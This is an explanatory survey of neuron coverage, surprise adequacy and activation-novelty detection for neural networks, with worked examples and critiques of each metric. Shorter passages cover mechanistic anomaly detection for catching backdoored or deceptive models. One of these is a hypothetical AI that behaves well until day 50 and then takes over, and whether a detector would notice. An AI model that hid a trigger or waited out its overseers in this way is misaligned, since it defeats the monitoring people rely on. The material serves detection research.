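# Can New Activation Patterns Reveal Untested or Deceptive Behaviour in AI Models?

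## Activations and what it means for a pattern to be new

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through a long series of small calculations. Training sets the rules for these calculations by adjusting them until the network does well on a large set of examples, and the result is usually too complicated to read like ordinary code. But people can record the intermediate numbers, and two groups of researchers treat an unfamiliar pattern in them as a warning. Software engineers use the recordings to judge how much of a network a set of tests has exercised, while safety researchers use them to notice when a model in use is working in a way that did not occur when people were checking it.

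### Units, layers and activations

The basic part of a network is the unit, or neuron. It takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through an activation function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) includes among its examples LeNet, a family of small image classifiers that read 28-by-28-pixel grey images of handwritten digits.

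A unit's activation is the number it outputs. Suppose a unit has inputs of 0.5 and 0.2, weights of 2 and −1, and a bias of −0.3. The weighted inputs and bias add up to 0.5, so the unit outputs 0.5. If the second input rises to 0.9, the total falls to −0.2, and the unit outputs 0 because the total is negative. The last layer of a digit classifier has ten units, one per digit, and the network's answer is the digit whose unit has the largest activation. An activation pattern is the list of many units' activations on one input to the network, so a layer of 40 units gives a list of 40 numbers.

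Most language models use a different layout, the transformer. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. Each layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back. Attention layers carry information from one token to another. Feed-forward layers handle each token separately, and their units are much like those of the digit classifier.

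The word "neuron" can mean a single entry in any of these lists, as *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) points out, and researchers differ on which entries they count. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) count the outputs of attention layers and the units of feed-forward layers, but not the queries, keys and values, the intermediate quantities used to compute attention. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) does count the queries, keys and values. A claim that tests have activated 80 per cent of a model's neurons therefore means little unless the reader knows which entries were counted as neurons.

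Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the axes of the residual stream, and rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it in the same way, without changing the model's behaviour. Every coordinate would change, but the straight-line distance between any two patterns would stay the same. So a rule based on whether coordinate 17 has ever exceeded 0.5 depends on an arbitrary choice of axes, while a rule based on straight-line distance does not.

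Text also produces an activation for each unit at every token, whereas an image classifier's final layers produce only one per unit for each image. Ren and colleagues average each unit's activations over all the tokens of an input. This makes inputs of different lengths comparable, but it dilutes brief activations. For example, a unit that reaches 10 on one token and stays at 0 on 99 others averages 0.1.

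Some researchers use sparse autoencoder features instead of single units. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller program trained on a model's recorded activations while the model itself stays fixed. It turns a list of activations x into a much longer list z = σ(W(x − b) + c), then rebuilds x from z. Training sets W, b and c, and σ never outputs a negative number. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) describes the usual training goal, which is to rebuild x accurately while keeping z sparse, so that most of its entries are zero on any one input. Each entry of z corresponds to a direction in the original activations, called a feature. To find out what a feature stands for, researchers look at the inputs on which it is strongest, a procedure that *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) sets out. If those inputs are all passages about medicines, they label the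 feature "medicines".

### Four choices behind the word "new"

Whether an activation pattern counts as new depends on which inputs researchers treat as known (the reference set), which internal numbers they record and in what form (the representation), how they measure the gap between two patterns (the distance), and how large a gap must be before they decide it matters (the threshold). The novelty score is the size of the gap.

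Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) state all four choices explicitly in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*. Their reference set is the training images that the network classified correctly, sorted by class. They record one layer near the output, keeping only whether each unit is on (above zero) or off. Their distance is the Hamming distance, the number of units whose states differ, and their threshold is a whole number γ. If γ is 1 and the only stored pattern is off-off-on, the monitor accepts that pattern and the three that differ from it in one unit, and warns about all others. In their illustration, a network classifies a scooter as a car, and the monitor reports that no car in the training data produced a similar pattern.

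Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, keep the actual values and draw a box around them that spans each unit's lowest to highest value in training. Their toy network has a layer of two units and no biases. For the four training inputs of one class, the layer outputs (0.3, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.4, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48), so the box runs from 0.3 to 0.52 for the first unit and from 0.45 to 0.51 for the second.

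Now take the input behind (0.4, 0.48) and double every number in it, roughly as if an image had become twice as bright. Without biases, a ReLU network doubles all its activations too, and the layer gives (0.8, 0.96). Whether that is new depends on each choice in turn:

- **Representation.** The pair lies outside the box, so its values are new. Both units were on before and both are on now, so its on/off pattern is familiar.
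- **Distance.** Measured by straight-line distance, the pair is far from every stored one. Measured by angle, it has not moved, because doubling a list of numbers leaves its direction alone.
- **Threshold.** The pair overshoots the box by 0.28 and 0.45. A monitor that tolerates an overshoot of 0.5 accepts it.
- **Reference set.** If the training data had also included each input at double strength, the box would have stretched to contain the pair.

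The on/off representation also has this blind spot in ReLU networks with biases. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that an input scaled up far enough enters a region that it never leaves with further scaling, and where a single linear formula describes the whole network. After that, no unit switches on or off, however extreme the input becomes.

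The reference set can also depend on the network's answer. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, point out that an input may be surprising for the class the network assigns it but not compared with the training data as a whole. They score novelty in two ways, by estimating the density of training patterns around the new one and by measuring straight-line distance. Other researchers use the Mahalanobis distance, which corrects for how units vary together.

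No level of detail for describing past patterns is neutral. Cheng and colleagues point out that every input in use looks new if the description is too fine, and none does if it is too coarse.

### Two inferences from novelty

Before deployment, testers want to find more new activation patterns. A test suite is the set of inputs they try on a model, and a coverage criterion is a rule for which internal states the suite must reach. The idea comes from ordinary software, where a line of code that no test has run may contain a bug the tests could not have revealed. For networks, the argument is that if no test has produced some internal state, the behaviour that goes with it is untested and may hide a fault. The analogy is loose because a test of an ordinary program runs only some of its lines, whereas Usman and colleagues note that almost every test of a network exercises almost every neuron,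 and tests differ in the values those neurons take.

A fault can mean either an input on which the model behaves wrongly or the defect that causes the behaviour. One defect can produce thousands of such inputs, so it matters which of the two a study counts. Ren and colleagues give an example from a model that judges whether two questions mean the same thing. The model still answers correctly when "How" is misspelled as "Htow", but its answer flips when "medicine" is misspelled as "medicwne", which makes the second input a fault.

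Once a model is in use, a new activation pattern becomes a reason for suspicion. Mark Xu, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explained the idea to Filan (2023) using the example of a widget factory. The staff don't know what a bad widget looks like, but they know that the average one is good, so they measure every widget and refuse to sell those far from the average. By the same reasoning, a model in an unfamiliar internal state may be doing something unsafe. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes that developers could then shut the system down and retrain it on the input that raised the alarm. The detection is "mechanistic" because it looks for unusual reasons behind an output rather than unusual inputs or outputs themselves.

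An alarm of this kind could have several causes:

- **Distribution shift** is a difference between the inputs a model meets in use and those it was trained or tested on. A road-sign classifier trained on daytime photographs meets it at nightfall.
- **A backdoor** is a behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. A classifier might read every stop sign correctly except those with a yellow sticker. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) stresses that such models behave normally under almost all conditions, which is why ordinary testing tends to miss them.
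- **Deception** is output meant to give someone a false belief, from a model that represents the truth. A model that names the wrong capital because it never learned the right one has made an error. If it has the right one represented internally and gives the wrong one in order to mislead, it is deceiving.

Developers who already know what they are looking for can instead train a probe, a simple classifier that learns to detect one property from labelled activations. For example, they might record a model's activations on a thousand true and a thousand false sentences and fit a formula that separates the two sets. Training a probe for deception would require examples of deception, and nobody has a good collection of real cases from future models. Novelty detectors appeal to people worried about deception mainly because they need only examples of normal operation.

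Both inferences start from claims that are close to true by definition. The first is that an unexercised state is untested, and the second is that earlier checks don't show how a model will behave in an unfamiliar state. It takes evidence to show that untested states contain more faults than tested ones, or that unfamiliar states are more dangerous than familiar ones.

### Scoring a detector

Researchers usually summarise such evidence with two figures, one of which is the AUROC. This is the chance that a detector gives a random bad input a higher novelty score than a random harmless one. Suppose three bad inputs score 9, 7 and 4, and four harmless ones score 8, 3, 2 and 1. The bad input scores higher in ten of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 10 divided by 12, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. A value well under 0.5 would mean that the harmless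 inputs tend to get higher novelty scores than the bad ones.

AUROC involves no threshold, but a monitor in use needs one. If this detector flags everything above 5, it catches two of the three bad inputs and flags one of the four harmless ones, a false positive rate of 25 per cent. Raising the threshold to 8.5 brings that rate to zero, but the detector then misses two of the three bad inputs. Even a low false positive rate can be a problem when bad cases are rare. At a rate of one per cent, a million harmless requests would produce 10,000 false alarms.

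How useful a detector is depends largely on what the researchers labelled "bad". A detector that separates night-time photographs from daytime ones with an AUROC of 0.95 may be useless for separating right answers from wrong ones.

### New inputs, new patterns, new behaviour and harm

A new input does not always produce a new activation pattern. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) adjust random noise until its activations at a chosen stage of a network match those of a natural image. The result can still look like noise to a person, but from that stage onward the network processes it as it would the natural image. Activations at earlier stages generally differ, so the same input can produce a new pattern at one layer and a familiar one at a later layer. Conversely, ARC notes that a model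 may handle a perfectly innocuous input in an anomalous way, as well as an outlier in the normal way.

A new pattern does not always bring new behaviour. The doubled input in the toy network falls outside the box, but doubling multiplies all the output values by the same amount, so the largest stays the largest and the network gives the same class. A familiar pattern also does not guarantee familiar behaviour if the representation is coarse. In the same network, the pairs (0.4, 0.48) and (0.02, 0.33) belong to different classes, although both units are on in each pair.

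New behaviour is often harmless, and sometimes it is what people want. Filan suggested to Xu that an AI system asked to keep people healthy might invent a new drug, unlike anything it had done in training. Xu gave a more ordinary example, in which a model trained only on dates before 2023 is deployed in 2024 and the date alone could trigger the detector. He hopes that a good detector would ignore such superficial novelty. A model that adds two numbers larger than any in its training, using the same method as always, should not count as anomalous, even though some of its activations may take values that nobody has recorded.

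Harmful behaviour need not be new. If the reference set already contains a bad behaviour, the detector classifies it as normal, so Xu assumes that the set is clean. *TMT* (2026), a paper on robots with backdoors, describes a less obvious case. A backdoored robot can go after the wrong object through a series of individually plausible movements, while one without a backdoor departs from its usual patterns on an unfamiliar task. *TMT* therefore raises the question of whether novelty scores can distinguish the two.

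Filan's hardest case for Xu was an AI system that follows a single plan to behave well until day 50 and then take over. On day 50 it is still following that plan, so it is not clear that anything inside it is new. Xu answered that a proper explanation of its good behaviour in training would have to include the fact that its check for whether it was before day 50 always returned true. On day 50 the check returns false, so the explanation no longer holds. Filan was not fully persuaded, because a person who learns chess thinks about new problems but, at a high enough level, still reasons as before. A description loose enough to call that "the same reasoning" might also cover a system that has been waiting for its chance all along.

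## How neuron coverage is measured

In ordinary software, code coverage is the share of a program's lines that a test suite runs. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, adapted this measure to neural networks. They illustrate the danger of low coverage with a program whose bug appears only when the input is one number out of about four billion. Random tests would almost certainly miss the bug, but a coverage report would show that the faulty line had never run.

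Code coverage is nearly useless for a neural network, because the same lines of code run whatever the input is, and the network's behaviour depends on its learned weights. When Pei and colleagues fed ten random test inputs to each of 15 networks, the inputs ran all of the code in every case but strongly activated less than 34 per cent of the neurons. So they proposed counting activated neurons instead of lines of code.

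### Neuron coverage and its threshold

Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input drives above a threshold t. If N is the set of neurons, T the test suite and out(n, x) the output of neuron n on input x, then

NC(T) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x ∈ T}| / |N|

The formula for neuron coverage in *DeepXplore* has "for all x" instead of "for at least one x", and *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) repeats the mistake. Read literally, the formula would count only the neurons that every test activates, so adding a test could never raise coverage. Pei and colleagues' description of their experiments makes clear that a neuron counts as covered if at least one input activates it.

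Harel-Canada and colleagues give an example network with five hidden neurons and one output neuron. Four of the six have activations above 0, so coverage at a threshold of t = 0 is 4/6, or 67 per cent. Only one has an activation above 0.75, so coverage at t = 0.75 is 1/6, or 17 per cent. If a second input pushed a different neuron above 0.75, coverage would rise to 2/6. A third input that pushed only those same two neurons above 0.75 would not increase it, however unusual the input was in other ways.

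The choice of threshold matters just as much on real networks. Usman and colleagues ran the standard 10,000 test images of handwritten digits through LeNet-1, the smallest of the LeNet classifiers. Coverage was 100 per cent at a threshold of 0, 62 per cent at 0.2, 31 per cent at 0.5 and 24 per cent at 0.75. Pei and colleagues had measured 58 per cent on their own copy of LeNet-1, using the same images and a threshold of 0.75. A coverage figure therefore means little without its threshold, and figures from different studies may not be comparable even when the thresholds match.

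Part of the difficulty is that layers work on different numerical scales. Where this is so, Pei and colleagues rescale each neuron's output before applying the threshold, using

scaled output = (out − min) / (max − min)

where min and max are the lowest and highest outputs in the neuron's layer on that input. The most active neuron in each layer then scores 1 on every input, so it passes any threshold below 1. A neuron can also become covered without any change in its own output, because the others in its layer have fallen. And if an input doubles every output in a layer, as in the toy network described earlier, the scaled values stay exactly the same.

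The analogy with lines of code also has weak points. With a threshold of 0.75, a neuron at 0.7 counts as uncovered but still passes its value on, whereas a line of code that doesn't run has no effect. Pei and colleagues motivate their criterion with a picture of a clown, which might strongly activate both a "nose" neuron and a "red" neuron and lead the network to call the clown a car. But neuron coverage counts neurons one at a time. A test suite containing an ordinary face and a red car covers both neurons, and the coverage report doesn't show that the combination is untested.

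Some evidence suggests that active neurons reflect what a network is doing. In a digit classifier with 268 neurons, Pei and colleagues found that each image activated about 84. Two images of the same digit shared an average of 74 active neurons, while two images of different digits shared 46. Different classes therefore use somewhat different neurons, but this is far from showing that each neuron carries out a separate rule.

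DeepXplore is also a program that creates tests. It takes several networks trained for the same task and an image that all of them classify as, say, a car. It then adjusts the image in small steps to increase the following sum, using calculus to find the direction of each step:

(the other networks' confidence in "car") − λ₁ × (one chosen network's confidence in "car") + λ₂ × (the output of a neuron that no test has yet activated)

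The first two terms push the networks to disagree. Disagreement suggests that at least one network is wrong, so no one has to label the image. The last term raises coverage. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between these aims.

### Finer definitions of a new state

Once a neuron has passed the threshold, it cannot add any more to neuron coverage, so *DeepXplore*'s successors divided each neuron's behaviour more finely. *DeepGauge* (2018) first runs the training data through the network and records the lowest and highest output of each neuron n, called lowₙ and highₙ. Henzinger and colleagues use the same limits for the sides of their box. The main criteria follow, with N now standing for the number of neurons.

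| Criterion | Formula | What counts as a new state |
|---|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage | sections reached ÷ (k × N) | A value in a section of the training range that no test has reached, after dividing each neuron's range into k equal sections |
| Boundary coverage | (neurons driven above highₙ + neurons driven below lowₙ) ÷ 2N | A neuron's first value above its training range, or its first below |
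| Strong-activation coverage | neurons driven above highₙ ÷ N | A neuron's first value above its training range |
| Top-k coverage | neurons that rank among the k most active in their layer on some input ÷ N | A neuron's first appearance among the k most active |

The doubled input from the toy network shows how much these definitions differ. Suppose the four training inputs in that example are the whole training set, so the two neurons have ranges of 0.3 to 0.52 and 0.45 to 0.51. The test suite contains one input, with activations (0.4, 0.48), and a tester adds the doubled version, with activations (0.8, 0.96). Both neurons are now above their ranges, so strong-activation coverage rises from 0 to 100 per cent and boundary coverage from 0 to 50 per cent. k-multisection coverage stays the same because it ignores values outside the range. Neuron coverage at a threshold of 0 also stays the same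 because both neurons were already on, and so does top-1 coverage because the second neuron is still the more active one.

Full k-multisection coverage needs at least k tests, because each input gives a neuron one value, which can fall in only one of its k sections. A single test can therefore achieve coverage of at most 1/k. On LeNet-1, Usman and colleagues' 10,000 images covered 95 per cent of the sections with k = 10 and 60 per cent with k = 1,000.

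The same images reached less than 1 per cent of the boundary states, which Usman and colleagues take as a sign that the test images closely resemble the training images. Coverage was much higher when Ren and colleagues tested a language model, a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The 5,000 ordinary texts they used, all of which the model classified correctly, reached 45 per cent of the boundary states. Coverage accumulates, so 5,000 texts can cover a large share of these states even if each one pushes only a few different neurons slightly beyond their training range. An activation outside the training range is therefore weak evidence by itself that an input is strange, at least in a model with this many neurons.

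Coarse criteria have the opposite problem with such models, because coverage reaches or nears 100 per cent and hardly any further input can count as new. On BERT, an older and smaller language model, the original texts alone gave 100 per cent neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.25 and 99.9 per cent at 0.5.

### Surprise adequacy

These criteria all score a test suite by how many states it reaches. Surprise adequacy, the measure by Kim, Feldt and Yoo mentioned earlier, starts by scoring a single input. It compares the full list of a layer's activations with those from the training data, which *DeepGauge* uses only to set limits for each neuron. An unusual combination of values can therefore count as surprising even if each value is ordinary.

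For the likelihood-based form, write α(x) for the list of activations that input x produces in a chosen layer. As *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* (2019) sets out, the density estimate is

f(x) = (1/M) × Σᵢ K(α(x) − α(xᵢ))

where the sum runs over M training inputs and K is a bell-shaped function that is large when its argument is near zero. Each training pattern thus contributes a small hill, and f(x) is the height of the landscape at the new pattern. A familiar input has a high f(x), so a surprise score has to turn this around, for example by taking −log f(x). (*Test Selection* prints the density itself as the score, which would make the most familiar inputs the most "surprising".)

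The distance-based form is a ratio of two straight-line distances:

DSA(x) = a / b

Here a is the distance from the new pattern to the nearest training pattern of the class the network assigns to x, and b is the distance from that neighbour to the nearest training pattern of any other class. Dividing by b adjusts for the distance between classes, since a distance of 0.5 is large if the nearest other class is 0.5 away but small if it is 50 away.

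In the toy network, suppose (0.02, 0.33) is the only training pattern of another class. The doubled input at (0.8, 0.96) is about 0.56 from the nearest pattern of its own class, (0.52, 0.48). That neighbour is about 0.52 from the other class, so the doubled input scores about 1.06. An input of the same class at (0.41, 0.48) is only 0.01 from its nearest neighbour, which is about 0.41 from the other class, so it scores about 0.02.

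*Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (2019) stresses that earlier coverage criteria did not assess inputs individually. Under neuron coverage, an input's contribution depends on which tests came before it, whereas surprise adequacy gives each input its own score. This is a novelty score in the sense that safety researchers use, with the training data as the reference set. In *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021) studied how well it detects inputs from outside the training distribution.

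To measure coverage, testers choose an upper limit U for the score, divide the range from 0 to U into equal buckets, and count the share of buckets that contain at least one test. With U = 2 and ten buckets, the two toy inputs fall in the first and sixth, so coverage is 20 per cent. A suite of only bizarre inputs would have low coverage because it would leave the low buckets empty. Kim, Feldt and Yoo want a suite to range from inputs much like the training data to very different ones. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) summarises their view of a good test input as "sufficiently but not overly surprising". Testers therefore want scores spread across the range, while someone using the same score to monitor a model in use cares mainly about the top end.

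The upper limit and the number of buckets are arbitrary, and they affect the result. With U = 1, the doubled input would not have increased coverage, because it falls outside the range.

### NLC: measuring spread instead of counting states

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2023), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, object to this reliance on thresholds, sections and buckets. They argue that neuron outputs are continuous and the neurons in a layer work together, so it makes little sense to divide each neuron's output into ranges and count them separately. They set out eight requirements for a better criterion. It should describe continuous outputs, capture correlations between neurons, reflect how a layer's outputs are distributed and respond to how densely they cluster. It should also be able to use the training data, run efficiently as matrix arithmetic, update with little computation as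 tests arrive and have no settings for the user to choose.

Their proposal, NLC (short for NeuraL Coverage), measures how widely a test suite spreads a layer's activations. For a single neuron the measure is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. For a pair of neurons i and j it is the covariance

cᵢⱼ = average of (outᵢ − meanᵢ) × (outⱼ − meanⱼ)

which is positive if the two tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance. For a layer of m neurons, NLC adds up the absolute values of all m × m covariances and divides by m². The score for the network is the sum over its layers:

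NLC = Σ over layers of (1/m²) × Σᵢⱼ |cᵢⱼ|

Suppose two tests of a two-neuron layer produce the activations (0, 0) and (2, 2). Each neuron has mean 1 and variance 1, and their covariance is also 1. The four entries of the covariance matrix add up to 4, and dividing by the number of entries gives an NLC of 1.

Adding two tests that produce (0, 2) and (2, 0) gives the suite new combinations, in which one neuron is on and the other off, that a tester would presumably want. The variances stay at 1, but the covariance drops to 0 because the neurons no longer rise and fall together. The entries now add up to 2, so NLC falls from 1 to 0.5, even though the suite has twice as many tests and covers every corner of the square.

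### What a coverage criterion has to do

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, consider this kind of behaviour disqualifying. (The group includes two of the three inventors of surprise adequacy.) They hold that any coverage criterion needs three properties:

- It must be monotonic. If suite Y contains every test in suite X, then Y must score at least as high as X, since adding a test cannot undo what earlier tests have exercised.
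- It must be independent of order, so that the same tests give the same score whichever of them runs first.
- It must be bounded. There has to be a known maximum, or testers can't tell how much remains to be done or when to stop.

In their example, two tests give one neuron activations of +10 and −10, so the mean is 0 and the variance is (100 + 100)/2 = 100. Adding two tests with activations of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5. The larger suite therefore scores lower, although the added tests may well be interesting boundary cases.

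This happens often on real models. Ren and colleagues point out that a new value lowers a neuron's variance when it lies within roughly one standard deviation of the mean. If a neuron's outputs follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of ordinary inputs produce values in that range. When they added thousands of altered texts to their original test suites, the plain version of NLC fell on all three language models they report.

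Yuan and colleagues knew that a new input could lower the variance, so they update the score only when an input raises it. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues reply that this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the score is 100, and the rule discards +5 and −5 because they would lower it. If +5 and −5 come first, the score is 25, and adding +10 and −10 raises it to only 62.5.

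Kim, Humbatova and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice by computing NLC for three image classifiers on two sets of test images, shuffling each set 20 times. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the lowest of the 20 scores was between 0.84 and 4.22 per cent below the highest, depending on the network. On ImageNet, which has larger images and 1,000 classes, the gap was between 7.46 and 10.42 per cent. Without shuffling, repeated runs gave identical scores.

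The differences that testers care about may not be much larger than this 10 per cent gap. In Ren and colleagues' experiments on Llama 2, adding texts that the model misclassified changed the update-only-if-higher version of NLC by between −1 and +6 per cent. An order effect of the size seen on ImageNet could easily hide such a change.

The older criteria avoid these problems because they count discrete states. A section of a neuron's range stays covered once a test has reached it, the order of the tests doesn't change the result, and the maximum is 100 per cent. A raw surprise score has no upper limit, but sorting scores into a fixed set of buckets restores all three properties. These measures behaved like coverage because of the thresholds and buckets that Yuan and colleagues set out to remove.

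Yuan and colleagues argue that coverage of a network is not comparable to coverage of a program, and that developers should simply maximise NLC. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues accept that a score like this could guide a program that searches for new tests, since the search only has to compare options. The score cannot show that testing is 80 per cent complete. That distinction seems fair, but the older criteria's percentages need caution too. Some neurons may never pass the threshold on any realistic input, in which case 100 per cent cannot be reached and nobody knows the true maximum. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary software has unreachable code too.

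They raise two further problems with the formula. The first is that summing absolute covariances discards the structure NLC is supposed to capture. For example, suppose three neurons each have a variance of 4. In one case, the second neuron has a covariance of 1 with both the first and the third. In the other, the first and third have a covariance of 2 and the second is unrelated to either. Both matrices sum to 16, so NLC cannot distinguish a chain from an isolated pair. The determinant, which measures the volume of the cloud of activations, can, because it is 56 for the chain and 48 for the pair. However, it takes more computation and would not make the score monotonic.

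The second problem is that layers with large outputs dominate the score. In ResNet50, an image classifier with 54 layers, the final layer contributed about 91 per cent of the NLC score on ImageNet, and its share was above 89 per cent for every network and data set that Kim, Humbatova and colleagues tried. NLC was therefore mostly measuring the network's output, although it is meant to summarise the whole network. The researchers suggest reporting a separate figure for each layer, as programmers report code coverage for each file, though one test suite may then score higher than another on some layers and lower on others.

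A continuous criterion that meets all three requirements may still be possible. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues mention measures based on volume, and the one-neuron example suggests how such a measure could meet the first two. The range from −10 to +10 has a length of 20, and adding +5 and −5, in either order, doesn't change that length. But such a measure would not increase when new values fill in the middle of the range, and it would still need a limit set by some other means.

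### What the criteria cost on large models

A sound criterion can still take too much memory or computing time to use. Ren and colleagues worked out how both grow for each criterion with the size of a language model. The table applies their memory formulas to a layer of 4,000 neurons and shows which criteria they went on to test.

| Criterion | Items to keep track of | Tested by Ren and colleagues? |
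|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 4,000 | Yes |
| Boundary or strong-activation coverage | 12,000 | Yes |
| k-multisection coverage, k = 100 | 408,000 | Yes |
| NLC | 16 million | Yes |
| On/off combinations of any three neurons in the layer | 85 billion | No |
| On/off combinations along paths through three such layers | 512 billion | No |

The last two criteria count combinations of neurons instead of single ones, which is meant to fix the weakness shown by the clown picture. They become infeasible because the number of combinations grows too quickly. Going from three neurons to four multiplies the 85 billion by about 2,000.

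Sign-sign coverage is also impractical, in this case because it takes too much computation. Measuring it means comparing every test with every other to find pairs in which one neuron changes sign, the others in its layer don't, and a neuron in the next layer changes sign as a result. By Ren and colleagues' formula, a suite of 5,000 tests on a model with 100,000 neurons would take about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ steps, compared with 500 million for neuron coverage.

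Ren and colleagues also leave out top-k coverage, but the case against it is weaker. Their high memory figure comes from a variant that stores whole patterns of the k most active neurons. The basic criterion only requires ranking the neurons in each layer and storing one yes-or-no entry per neuron, which takes little computation or memory.

NLC is near the limit of what is practical for large models. The computation needed to update it must grow with the square of a layer's width, as Ren and colleagues say, because a layer of 4,000 neurons has 16 million covariances and a new input can change all of them. Yuan and colleagues' estimate, which is roughly the number of neurons, must therefore be too low. For a model with 100 layers of 16,000 neurons each, storing the covariances at four bytes apiece would take about 100 gigabytes, which is awkward but possible.

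Surprise adequacy also slows down as the training set grows, because both of its original forms compare each new input with the stored training patterns. Scoring 10,000 digit images against 60,000 training images takes up to 600 million comparisons. Weiss and colleagues wrote a faster version that gives the same results and cuts the time by up to 97 per cent. A variant based on the Mahalanobis distance avoids the comparisons by storing only an average and a covariance matrix for each class. For a general language model, the activations from all the training text would be far too large to store. Testers would have to pick a sample of the text, and what counts as surprising would depend on the sample they picked.

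How long coverage takes to calculate depends on the code as well as the criterion. Yuan and colleagues found that calculating coverage took over 80 per cent of the testing time with the published code for earlier criteria, and that rewriting the loops as matrix operations made the calculation more than 100 times faster.

Ren and colleagues also measured running times on actual models for the criteria that need the least computation. They generated 10,000 new texts by random changes and used coverage to decide which ones to develop further. For classification tasks, neuron coverage took about 97 seconds, and a combination of neuron, boundary and strong-activation coverage took about 265 seconds. For translation and summarisation, where the models are larger and produce whole passages of text, neuron coverage took about 36 minutes and the combination just over two hours. The largest model in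 the study had 7 billion parameters.

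## Does higher coverage find more faults?

Measuring coverage is worth the effort only if test suites with higher coverage tend to find more faults. Researchers have disagreed about whether they do almost since the first coverage criteria appeared, partly because they have counted different things as faults and made different comparisons.

The early results were encouraging, as Harel-Canada and colleagues recount. Pei and colleagues found that generated tests with higher neuron coverage also tended to differ more from one another. *DeepTest* (2018), which describes a program that alters road images to test self-driving cars, gave some preliminary evidence that coverage rises with the number of defects found. *DeepGauge* reported that most of its criteria went up when adversarial examples joined an ordinary test suite. (An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very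 slightly, so that the model gets it wrong.)

The *DeepGauge* result is easy to overinterpret because adding almost any new inputs will raise coverage under its criteria. To show that the errors matter, one has to add the same number of altered inputs that the model still gets right, and check whether they raise coverage less.

### Robustness and retraining

Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) published an early paper questioning whether higher coverage helps find faults, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*. They found adversarial examples throughout the space that the criteria divide into states. If errors are that widespread, a program that searches for them will find some in whichever states it visits, so higher coverage contributes little to finding them.

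Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019) ran a much larger experiment in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. They trained 25 image classifiers, attacked each in three ways, and retrained a copy on the adversarial examples from each attack, for a total of 100 models. They then ran the same standard test images through the models to see whether models with higher coverage were also more robust. One of their robustness measures, the CLEVER score, estimates how much an input has to change before the model's answer can change. Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with this score, between −0.16 and −0.29 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. The only positive correlation, for strong-activation coverage on CIFAR-10, was low.

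A tester has one model and wants to know which of two suites will find more faults in it. Dong and colleagues instead compared many models on one suite per data set, so a model might score high simply because of how its layers are built.

Their second experiment is closer to practice, because developers usually repair a model by retraining it on the tests it failed. The researchers measured how much each batch of adversarial examples raised coverage and how much retraining on that batch changed the model's robustness. They found no relation between the two, except a negative one for top-k coverage on CIFAR-10. They also warn that some of their correlations changed with the type of network. Models from the GoogLeNet family, which have wide layers, often gave the opposite results to the others.

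Yan and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion using DeepHunter, a program that alters images and uses coverage to guide the search. Retraining on its tests raised coverage without a matching rise in model quality. Yang, Shi and colleagues repeated the work on four data sets and nine models in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022). As a control, they sorted the generated tests by whether they raised coverage, retrained models on each group, and found no significant difference in quality.

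Both groups also found that DeepHunter produced fewer errors than gradient-based attacks, which use the model's own weights to work out which pixels to change. That comparison seems a little unfair to DeepHunter, because such attacks search directly for errors, while DeepHunter searches for new states and checks for errors along the way. In DeepHunter's favour, Yang and colleagues found that retraining on errors from one method did not repair the errors found by the other, even when they restricted DeepHunter to simple changes in pixel values. The coverage-guided search was apparently finding a different kind of failure, although some other part of DeepHunter may be responsible.

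### Making coverage the target

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested what happens when a program tries to raise coverage on purpose. They started from two standard attacks and added a term that rewards even activations. For one of the attacks, the program looks for a change to the image that minimises

c × (how far the model is from making an error) + (size of the change) + λ × (unevenness of the activations)

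The original attack already includes the weight c but not λ. A larger λ pulls a layer's activations closer to their average, which switches on some inactive neurons and so tends to raise neuron coverage.

The researchers built 2,095 suites of 100 images each by varying λ and other settings. They tested eight models, including digit classifiers, classifiers of small photographs and networks that steer a car. For each model, each attack and each of four thresholds, they correlated neuron coverage with the share of images the model got wrong. Of the 64 correlations, 2 were strongly positive (0.7 or more) and 33 were negative.

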